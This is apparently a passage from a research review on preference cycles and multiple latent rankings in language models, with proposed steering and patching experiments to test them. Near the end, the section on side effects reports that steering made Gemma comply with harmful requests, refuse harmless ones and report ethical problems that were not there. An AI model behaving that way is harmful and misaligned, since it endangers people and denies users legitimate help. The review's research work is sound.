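Most of the disagreement was between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, the direct answer about two offers differed significantly from the answer implied by their maximum prices in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons. In 2 to 12.5 percent, the two methods clearly favoured different offers. This resembles the preference reversals between choices and prices that regret theorists tried to explain. It isn't evidence of a preference cycle, because each kind of question could still produce a consistent ranking on its own.

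Ford and colleagues also ran checks using only the questions about two offers, comparing the direct answer for a pair with the total obtained by going through a third offer. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 66 of 96 checks, GPT-5.5 failed 37 and Qwen failed six. Qwen may have done better only because its answers were noisier, which makes disagreements harder to detect. Its answers about hotels were further from any single set of values than those of any other model. The direct and indirect comparisons clearly favored different offers in no more than four of the 96 checks for any model.

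We would expect an additive-difference rule to produce totals that depend on the route. If a model took the square root of each difference, several small steps would add up to more than one large step, and this could distort its dollar amounts even where its choices followed a ranking. But rounding every answer to the nearest $50 could have a similar effect. For all six models, the average error was larger when the researchers divided a change into eight or 16 steps than when they used two, which fits both explanations. They tried this on only four changes and did not ask people any of their questions. People's stated prices also depend on how someone asks for them.

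## Whether a language model's cycles reflect several rankings

A language model may choose in cycles because it has several rankings and follows different ones in different answers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue for this explanation in detail. They call such a model a "parliament of thoughts" and think it gets its several rankings from training, first on text by millions of authors with incompatible values and then on feedback from many annotators.

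### Four tasks with fifty items each

The study tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. The moral task came from the Moral Machine, an experiment about self-driving cars, and asked which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. Another task asked which of two jokes was funnier. The remaining two tasks had right answers and asked which US city had more people and which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life.

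Each model compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and in four wordings. Two of the wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging the jokes. The options were labelled with random letters, so that a preference for "A" wouldn't always favour the option listed first.

### The test against a single score

Chawla and colleagues first asked whether one noisy score per item could explain the answers. If it could, the choice probabilities should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, apart from sampling error. They measured how far each triple fell short of this condition and averaged the shortfalls. For example, if A beats B 90 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, but A beats C only 70 percent of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

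With a limited number of answers, some shortfall will appear by chance. To estimate how much, they calculated each item's average win rate and fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their averages. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve. The real shortfall significantly exceeded the simulated ones in nearly every case, and still did when they analysed each combination of wording and order separately. The median excess across those combinations ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 9.2 for OLMo 3 on the moral task.

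Except where the excess is tiny, this is good evidence against one score per item with independent noise. It is weaker evidence against a single ranking, which can produce such shortfalls if errors are more common on some pairs than others. Some triples are harder to explain by uneven errors. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

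Chawla and colleagues say that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This is true if each option has one score and the noise is independent. But in the older sense of the term, a random utility model lets the scores vary together in any way, which makes it a mixture of rankings. A chooser who uses each of Condorcet's three rankings a third of the time fits that definition and violates even weak stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues therefore reject one kind of random utility model, and they go on to propose another.

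The labels may also have caused some of the violations. In the published procedure, the experimenters draw two letters to label each pair of items and reuse them for every wording, order and repetition. If a model prefers some letters to others, an item's label can help it in one pair and hurt it in another, which can create cycles. Analysing each wording and order separately wouldn't remove this effect. Elsewhere the paper describes the letters as sampled when the model answers, which might mean a new draw for every question. Chawla and colleagues mention that they could have repeated the test with fixed labels, but they concentrated on wording and order.

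### How the mixture works

Their mixture has up to five components, each with its own score for every item. For each comparison, the model draws component *k* with probability πₖ. It then tosses a coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise tends to choose the item with the higher score in that component. Chawla and colleagues included the coin because language models often refuse to choose in hard cases or say that they are picking at random. The probability of choosing A over B is

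P(A over B) = π₁p₁ + … + π₅p₅

where

pₖ = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(θₖ(B) − θₖ(A)))

and θₖ(A) is A's score in component *k*. If a component scores A two points above B and tosses a coin 20 percent of the time, it picks A about 80 percent of the time.

They summarise the weights as an effective number of components. Two equal weights give 2, while weights of 90 and 10 percent give about 1.4. These are the estimates:

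| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

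(An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.)

The two highest counts are close to the limit of five, which may have kept them from going higher. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four components well but was less accurate with five.

Some components may come from the prompts. Chawla and colleagues seem to have fitted the mixture to answers pooled over all four wordings. If a model ranked the jokes one way as a comedian and another way without a role, the pooled answers would contain two equally common rankings. We would then expect a count of 2.00, which is GPT-OSS's count on jokes, though other weights could give the same figure. Fitting each wording separately would show whether the prompts are responsible.

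A count of one ranking doesn't guarantee that the model has only one either. Suppose a model misreads the moral question on 20 percent of trials and picks the person to save, which reverses its usual ranking. Under the formula, its choice probabilities are the same as those of a model that never misreads the question but tosses a coin on 40 percent of trials. The fit could therefore treat two opposite rankings as one ranking with noise.

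### Moral components in people and in two Gemma models

Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine and found three components. The largest, which they call vulnerability-protective, has 59 percent of the weight and favors sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second, a status-protective component, has 26 percent and favors sparing law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. The third has 15 percent and no clear interpretation.

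Gemma 4 has a single component, which resembles the main human component (a rank correlation of 0.68). The older and smaller Gemma 3 has two, and neither matches either human ethic. Following one of them would mean sparing a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller. Overall, the two models' rankings are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

This comparison is weak evidence that each component is a coherent system of values. Gemma 3 has two components but no ethic we can recognise. We can recognise one in Gemma 4, which has only one component. The human components are easier to accept as value systems because the answers came from many people, who may disagree with one another. They don't show that any one person alternates between protecting the vulnerable and protecting the successful.

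Chawla and colleagues also found that some models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, disagree overall but share some components. One of these two models has about five components and the other about four, which makes about 20 pairs to compare, so one or two pairs might look similar by chance.

### Values or confusion

Four of the seven models have at least two components on city populations, a factual question about which nobody has competing values. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main component and third in two others, which together have 41 percent of the weight. Qwen 2.5 is similarly inconsistent about Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items. They think the components reflect different values in the subjective tasks and confusion in the factual ones.

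The number of components doesn't separate the subjective tasks from the factual ones. Averaged over the seven models, it is 2.8 for moral dilemmas, 2.4 for half-lives, 2.3 for city populations and 2.0 for jokes, so the two subjective tasks have the highest and lowest averages. OLMo 3 has twice as many components on city populations as on moral dilemmas. Our only basis for calling one component a value and another a confusion is the subject of the question, and a model can be confused about moral questions too. Gemma 3's contrasting treatment of the pregnant woman and the child in the stroller could be an error about particular items, like DeepSeek-R1's error about Denver.

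A value should affect every item to which it applies. For instance, a component that protects children should protect a child it has never ranked, whereas a mistake about Denver doesn't help predict how a new city will be ranked. Chawla and colleagues' predictive test can't distinguish a value from such a mistake because it holds out pairs of items rather than whole items. They divided the pairs into five groups and predicted each group from the other four, so a component that misplaces Denver can be fitted to some of Denver's pairs and correctly predict the rest.

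### What the mixture leaves unexplained

In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out choices at least as well as the single-score models did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. Because the test used new pairs, the improvement is good evidence that many language models' choices contain more structure than one score per item can represent.

That structure doesn't have to be a set of rankings. The paper lists three ways in which transitive preferences could produce apparent cycles, but fits only the last to the data: comparing items on several dimensions, noise that is correlated across items, and combining several rankings. A comparator that places items on circles, like the General Preference Model, might also have predicted the new pairs better than a single score. The artificial data can't distinguish these explanations because they were generated from the mixture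 formula itself. It would be useful to know how many components the method returns for a chooser with one cyclic comparator and no rankings.

The number of components also poorly predicts where the mixture helps. The gains are small on jokes and city populations, which Chawla and colleagues attribute to the models having close to one component there. But they estimate more than one component for five of the seven models on jokes, and nearly five for OLMo 3 on city populations.

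The mixture is least able to account for the eight cases in the table with a count of 1.00, which all violate strong stochastic transitivity significantly more than a single score would predict. With only one component, the mixture is itself a single-score model, so it can't explain the excess. The excess is 3.3 percentage points for Gemma 4 on the moral task and 7.7 for OLMo 3 on half-lives, one of the largest in the study. It averages 3.3 points across these eight cases and 4.1 across the other 19 that the paper reports. If several rankings were the main cause of the violations, we would expect a much larger difference.

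These eight cases may contain many unrelated exceptions to one ranking. A second component is useful only if the exceptions roughly form a ranking of their own. Exceptions caused by the letters labeling the options, or by how a model compares two particular items, would not form such a ranking.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correlated noise from several rankings and have no independent evidence that the components exist inside the models. They also say that a model behaves only *as if* it had several rankings. Their conclusion that models are "better understood" as containing several rankings is therefore a claim about prediction, and that claim doesn't hold for the eight cases.

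### Why a mixture is not a vote

The paper compares the models' decisions to voting and says that a weighted aggregate of perspectives produces each answer. In the formula, however, the model draws one component for each comparison, and the others have no influence on the answer.

If a model answers each question using one of Condorcet's three rankings, drawn at random, it chooses each option in the cycle over the next with probability two thirds, whereas a majority vote of the three rankings would do so every time. In that case, the researcher applies majority rule by taking the more frequent answer to each question.

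It is also unclear when a language model would draw a ranking. A model that writes out its reasoning might settle on a standard early in the text and then apply it. But when a model answers immediately, the same prompt always leads to the same probabilities, and chance enters only when the software picks an answer from them. A probability of two thirds might then result from weighing all the considerations together.

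### Whether the choices fit any mixture

Adding components cannot raise the cycle sum above the mixture limit of 2. Each component in the formula itself acts like a mixture of rankings, because its noisy scores are equivalent to adding a random amount to every item's score and ranking the items by the totals. The coin is equivalent to picking a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Chawla and colleagues could have checked whether their data exceeded the limit, but they don't report doing so.

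In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by asking five other models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. The researchers used acts at six levels of severity and asked about each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly from each model and checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce them.

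A mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of the 60 sets, whereas 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. The mixture fitted five of the 12 sets from each of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, three from Grok 4.1 Fast, and none from Llama 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. So switching between rankings can't fully explain the choices in most sets.

The violations may be small, however. The probabilities are not estimated from a sample, so there is no sampling error to allow for, and even a slight excess fails the test. A model that chooses A over B and B over C 99 percent of the time, but A over C only 97 percent of the time, has a cycle sum of 2.01 and fails, even though it nearly always follows one ranking. Some failures may also come from the order in which the options are presented. Reversing that order changed either the ranking or the triples that violated transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons.

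Song and colleagues had found violations of the mixture far less often with gambles, and a mixture usually described the answers best for nine of their ten Llama models. But they estimated each probability from 20 answers, so their test would have missed small violations.

Wasson and colleagues also showed that averaged choice probabilities can fit a mixture even when the separate sets don't, although sets that all fit will always have an average that fits. For example, if a model's cycle sum on one triple is 2.4 under one wording, which is too high for a mixture, and 1.4 under another, the average is 1.9, which is low enough. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a mixture, including Gemini, which had not fitted one in any single set. Chawla and colleagues pooled answers over four wordings and two orders, which could hide violations in the same way.

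### Other evidence of several value profiles

Other researchers have found that one model can seem to have different values in different settings. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used a language model to classify the moral reasoning in other models' explanations. Judging acts by their consequences was the dominant approach in every language except Hindi, where duties and rules dominated. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five families of models labeled at least three quarters of their own answers as one of these two approaches, and that letting the models think first changed the proportions. The two approaches could correspond to two rankings only if the answers under each label were consistent with one another.

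The values a model appears to hold also depend on how they are measured. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, compared models' ratings of responses, their choices when values conflicted, and the values in their spontaneous answers. The ratings matched the choices fairly well but the spontaneous answers less closely, and the study found no single set of values that held across all the methods. A similar discrepancy appears when models evaluate gambles. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a forum post, suggests that choosing and pricing might elicit different modes of response, each coherent by itself, but its experiment can't distinguish this from other explanations.

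*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that models in the OLMo family represent different moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, along distinct but overlapping directions in their internal activity. This makes it more plausible that the models have separate moral criteria, but a model can represent a concern without using it to choose. The study also didn't check whether the overlap is specifically moral or just a response to emotional content.

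Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for the internal basis of a model's preferences. They asked Gemma 3 27B to choose between tasks, first as its usual helpful assistant and then as other characters, including an evil one. The evil character's preferences were slightly opposed to the assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15. The researchers then trained a linear formula to predict the assistant's preferences from the model's internal activity. When applied to the model's activity as the evil character, the same formula predicted that character's preferences with a correlation of 0.24. This correlation is weak, but we would expect a negative one if the formula had learned only what the assistant likes. Formulas trained on any one of the seven characters tested also partly predicted the preferences of each of the others.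 Two opposed rankings can therefore share part of a single mechanism for evaluating options, with the prompt changing which options it rates highly.

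## How to test for separate criteria by intervening on a model

Some explanations of a preference cycle predict the same choices, so an observer can't distinguish them by asking more questions about the same options. Suppose one model decides between each pair of flats by a vote among space, light and quiet, but chooses the losing flat a third of the time. A second model picks one of those criteria at random for each question and follows it without error. Both models choose A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3, and each answer is independent of the others.

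An experimenter can tell the two models apart by making both ignore space. The second model, which picks one criterion at random for each choice, then compares C with A by light or by quiet. C is ahead on both, so the model takes C every time instead of two times in three. The first model, which follows the majority of its criteria but sometimes makes mistakes, already favored C. It should still make mistakes, though perhaps fewer because the remaining two criteria agree.

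### What each explanation predicts

The next table gives the predictions without errors, with coin tosses to break ties. The last three columns are the choice probabilities once space no longer counts:

| How the model chooses | With all three criteria | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Ranking A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority vote | Cycle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
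| Equal mixture of the three rankings | 2/3 on every step of the cycle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots | Cycle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | Reverse cycle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selective integration, *w* from 0.1 to 0.85 | Cycle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selective integration, *w* below 0.1 | Cycle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A rule that never used space | Cycle | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the model decides by majority vote, C still beats A after space is removed, because the other two criteria had outvoted space in that comparison. The other two comparisons become ties, because space was in the majority and removing it leaves one criterion on each side. Rules that use the sizes of the differences don't produce ties. B leads A by 20 on light and trails by 10 on quiet, and C leads B by 19 on quiet and trails by 10 on light, which gives the ranking C, B, A. Under selective integration, however, C totals 29 + 20*w* and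 B totals 30 + 10*w*, so C beats B only if *w* is above 0.1.

Several rules still share a row of predictions. Shrinking or stretching the differences in space, instead of removing them, separates some of these. Suppose we multiply every flat's score for space by *k*:

| How the model chooses | The cycle persists when *k* is |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | anything above 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 0.14 to 1.73 |
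| Selective integration, *w* = 0.5 | 0.45 to 1.26 |
| Sum of squares (reverse cycle) | 0.61 to 1.44 |

Doubling the scores for space would not change a cycle produced by a vote, but it would turn each of the other cycles into the ranking A, B, C. An experimenter would have to estimate the scores to find the exact limits, but not to predict that the vote's cycle would stay the same.

After space is removed, a vote and an equal mixture have the same three probabilities, so average choices can't distinguish them. The experimenter has to ask all three questions while the model is in one state, meaning that whatever selects its ranking stays fixed, and check which answers occur together. In any one state, a mixture follows either light (B, C, A) or quiet (C, A, B). It chooses B over C only when it follows light, and A over B only when it follows quiet. A cycle needs both choices, so a mixture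 never produces one. A vote is tied on both pairs, and a coin toss settles each, so it produces a cycle a quarter of the time. The difference is larger with all three criteria in place, because an error-free vote then produces a cycle in every state and a mixture still never does.

### Removing an attribute from the descriptions

The simplest intervention needs no access to the model's internals. The experimenter finds three flats for which the model's choices form a stable cycle, gives all three the same floor area, and repeats the questions. Stating the same area is safer than deleting it, because a model that reads about a very quiet flat might assume it is in the suburbs and therefore large. If stating the area and deleting it give different results, such guesses are a likely cause.

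As a control, the descriptions can include something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the front door. Making the doors the same colour should leave the cycle intact. Equalising each criterion in turn also helps, because if the criteria are combined by a vote, a different choice should survive each time: C over A when space is equal, A over B when light is equal, and B over C when quiet is equal.

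The order of the options matters more here than in an ordinary test because the intervention is supposed to create ties. A model that picks the first option whenever it has no preference will answer "A or B?" with A and "B or C?" with B. Combined with a preference for C over A, these answers reproduce the original cycle, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that space had never mattered. Asking every question in both orders prevents this mistake.

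If the model merges space and light into one judgement of comfort, equalising floor area changes only part of a criterion.

### Steering one criterion inside the model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern in those numbers, and a probe is a formula that estimates a quantity, such as floor area, from them. The experimenter would fit a probe for floor area on descriptions of other flats, check it on new ones, and then alter the activations along the probe's direction while the model processes the descriptions of A, B and C.

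*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how models settle on a language to answer in, gives formulas for both kinds of change. If *h* is an activation, *d* a direction of length 1 and μ an average activation, then, leaving out a scaling factor, the two changes are

strengthen: *h* + α*d*

suppress: *h* − ((*h* − μ) · *d*)*d*

The second formula sets every flat's value along the space direction to the average and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged, so it is an internal version of giving all the flats the same floor area.

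Intermediate changes are also possible. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) set a graded quantity, how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, to chosen values, and this shifted the structures that the models preferred. The same technique could shrink or stretch the differences in space to find the limits in the second table.

A cycle that survives the intervention is hard to interpret, because a model can carry information without using it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes this point about probes in general. Zhou and colleagues found an example in which the models' activations contained error signals that could have driven learning from examples in the prompt but had no effect on the sentences the models produced. If a cycle survives, the model may not use space, or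 it may read space from somewhere the experimenter didn't change. To find out, the experimenter can keep the intervention in place and offer two flats that differ only in floor area. If the model still reliably takes the larger one, the intervention didn't stop it from using space.

An intervention may also shift a preference without visibly changing the model's choices. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) reports steering models' preferences for word orders such as "men and women". In Japanese and Chinese, where the probability of the preferred order was already almost 1, steering produced little visible change. A firm cycle would have the same problem, because all three of its probabilities are near 1. Measuring the log odds of the two answers, instead of counting choices, would reveal smaller shifts.

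### Fixing the state across comparisons

To test whether a model alternates between rankings, the experimenter needs to question it after it has settled on one. One way is to tell the model that it will compare flats on space, light and quiet, and let it write down how it intends to choose before it sees any of them. The experimenter then starts three separate conversations from that text, one for each pair of flats. The conversations are separate because in a single one the model might adjust its third answer to fit the first two, which would hide a cycle produced by a vote among criteria. Repeating the test with a few hundred such texts shows how often the three answers that start from the same text form a cycle.

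The method fails if the model picks its ranking after the saved text ends. A mixture that draws a new ranking for each question would then look exactly like a vote that is wrong a third of the time. Asking the same question many times from the same text reveals this failure. If the answers vary as much within one text as across texts, the text has not fixed the ranking.

Asking the model to write down a standard may also change how it chooses. A model that would otherwise have chosen by a vote among several criteria might name just one because it was asked for a standard, and then stick to it. The experimenter should therefore compare the average choice rates with and without the written text. If they differ, the result applies only when the model writes down a standard before choosing.

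Activation patching avoids the extra text by copying activations from one run of the model into another. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that the results of patching depend on which prompts the experimenter chooses, how much they copy, and how they measure the effect. When a model answers immediately, there may also be no earlier draw to copy.

### Training models whose rule is known

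An experimenter can check these methods only on models whose rules are known. One way is to generate thousands of imaginary flats with random scores and train small networks to choose between them, some by weighted sum, some by vote and some by mixture. A colleague who doesn't know which rule each network was trained on then applies the interventions and tries to identify it. The set should also include networks with a single cyclic comparator and no separate criteria, to measure how often the method falsely detects separate criteria.

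Training a network to reproduce a rule's choices doesn't guarantee that it uses the rule to make them. A network trained on a mixture's choices may learn to give each answer a probability of 2/3, without any ranking inside it. To build a real mixture, the experimenter has to add a random input that selects one of the rankings. A network might also reproduce a vote's choices without computing separate votes. It is safer to build the rule into the network's structure, with one part for each criterion and a fixed step to combine them, than to rely on training to produce it.

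Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show why such checks matter. They examined a standard test of circuits, the sets of components that supposedly produce a behaviour, using small models with known computations from a collection called InterpBench. The test keeps a circuit running and replaces the signals from the rest of the model. In one InterpBench model, the researchers compared the known circuit with altered versions of the same size. When they replaced the signals with zeros, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well scored higher in 72 percent of comparisons. This fell to 1 percent when they used signals from other prompts instead.

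### What researchers have steered so far

Mazeika and colleagues fitted probes that use a model's activations to predict how highly it scores an outcome. The probes did little better than chance in small models, but in larger ones they predicted choices nearly as well as scores fitted to the choices themselves. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on test questions from 41.7 to 79.6 percent. Training like this can change many preferences at once, so it wouldn't isolate a criterion.

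Gilg and colleagues report the strongest control over choices. They offered Gemma 3 27B two tasks at a time and steered it by adding the direction from their preference probe to the description of one task and subtracting it from the other. Depending on the sign, the model chose a given task about 1 or 99 percent of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. When the model played six other characters, steering moved the rate from about 5 to 95 percent on average. They found no comparable effect in the larger Qwen 3.5 122B.

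This shows that steering a direction can change a pairwise choice in at least one model, but this direction is the wrong kind for testing whether separate criteria vote on the choice. It seems to represent an overall evaluation, so steering it is like giving one option a bonus. A large enough bonus for flat C makes C win both its comparisons, which breaks the cycle whatever rule produced it.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, came closer to steering separate criteria. They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other, such as honesty against helpfulness, and had another language model judge how far each reply preserved each value. Their method gives every value a position on a shared axis. When two values conflict, it steers the model along that axis in a direction set by the difference between their positions, so it can construct a direction for one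 pair of values from data on other pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering one way rather than the other moved the judged balance between two values by 42.8 points on average, on a scale from −100 to 100. Directions fitted to the pair itself moved it by 59.0 points, and random directions by 3.2.

Che and Wu's formula assumes that the margins between values add up for any given activation: the margin of honesty over privacy plus that of privacy over autonomy equals that of honesty over autonomy. Under this assumption, three values can't form a cycle in one state. The experiments didn't test the assumption, so the success of the steering is not evidence against cycles. Even an agent that ranks its values firmly could still choose among options, such as flats, in a cycle.

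Other studies use methods that could help with this test. *BACH-V* (2026) steers a model along directions for values and measures how its answers shift when it faces the same choice many times, a measurement that a test on cycles would need. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares steering a whole moral direction with steering a few narrow features related to it.

None of these studies intervened on a preference cycle, and no known published study has. Chawla and colleagues say examining activations would strengthen their claim about several rankings, but leave this to future work.

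### Side effects, shared directions and damage

Steering often changes more than its target. When Gilg and colleagues strengthened their preference direction throughout a prompt, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0 to 65 percent. When they reversed it, the model refused some harmless requests. An experimenter who suppresses the space criterion therefore has to show that light and quiet still affect the model's choices as before, using pairs of flats that differ in only one of them. Another control is to apply the same change to an irrelevant passage. In one of Gilg and colleagues' tests, steering the relevant passage made the model report ethical problems that weren't there in 49 percent of cases, while steering a neutral passage of similar length did so in 2 percent.

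Steering strength also needs a limit. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracts directions for ten basic human values from Qwen2.5-7B and uses the strongest setting that lowers the model's MMLU score by less than five points. This guards against a general loss of ability, though a model could keep its MMLU score and still become worse at comparing flats.

A harder problem is that the criteria may share a direction. In Che and Wu's experiments, steering with a direction fitted to a different pair of values moved the balance by more than 10 points in 86 percent of 90 comparisons. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found one axis in Qwen2.5-14B that tracks both what the model approves of and what it accepts as true. They derived it from opinions on topics such as abortion, yet it had a correlation of 0.995 with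 an axis for true and false statements about the order of letters in the alphabet.

Overlap between criteria can make one decision rule look like another. Suppose suppressing space also halves every score for light. A weighted sum then gives A and B 25 points each, so they tie, as they would under a vote. But C has 39 points and beats B every time, whereas a vote would leave B and C tied. The experimenter therefore needs to test all three pairs and to suppress space, light and quiet separately. If suppressing any of the three changes the same choices in the same way, the experimenter has probably found a shared evaluation rather than three criteria.

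But a shared axis wouldn't prove that the model has only one criterion. Lu and colleagues found the most stable version of their axis at layer 28 of 48, and the model might already have combined several criteria into one judgement by then. Separate directions, if there are any, might be easier to find in earlier layers.

Finally, a cycle may break because the intervention has damaged the model. As Lu and colleagues steered a model harder along their axis, its reasoning deteriorated. For example, it claimed that "i" comes before "h" to defend a false answer about alphabetical order. Setting a signal to zero can also give the rest of the model inputs it never normally receives. Geng and colleagues' results suggest replacing the signal with typical values from other prompts instead. They examined 100 cases where the test had persistently ranked the worse circuit higher, and restoring selected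 signals from the intact model reversed the ranking in 96 of them.

The prediction table also helps distinguish suppressing a criterion from damaging the model. A damaged model's choice rates should drift towards 1/2 on all three pairs, but a vote with the space criterion suppressed still chooses C over A every time. If the damage affected only the hardest comparisons, the model might still choose consistently on one pair by chance. That pair would tend to be the same whichever criterion the experimenter suppressed, whereas under a vote it changes with the criterion.
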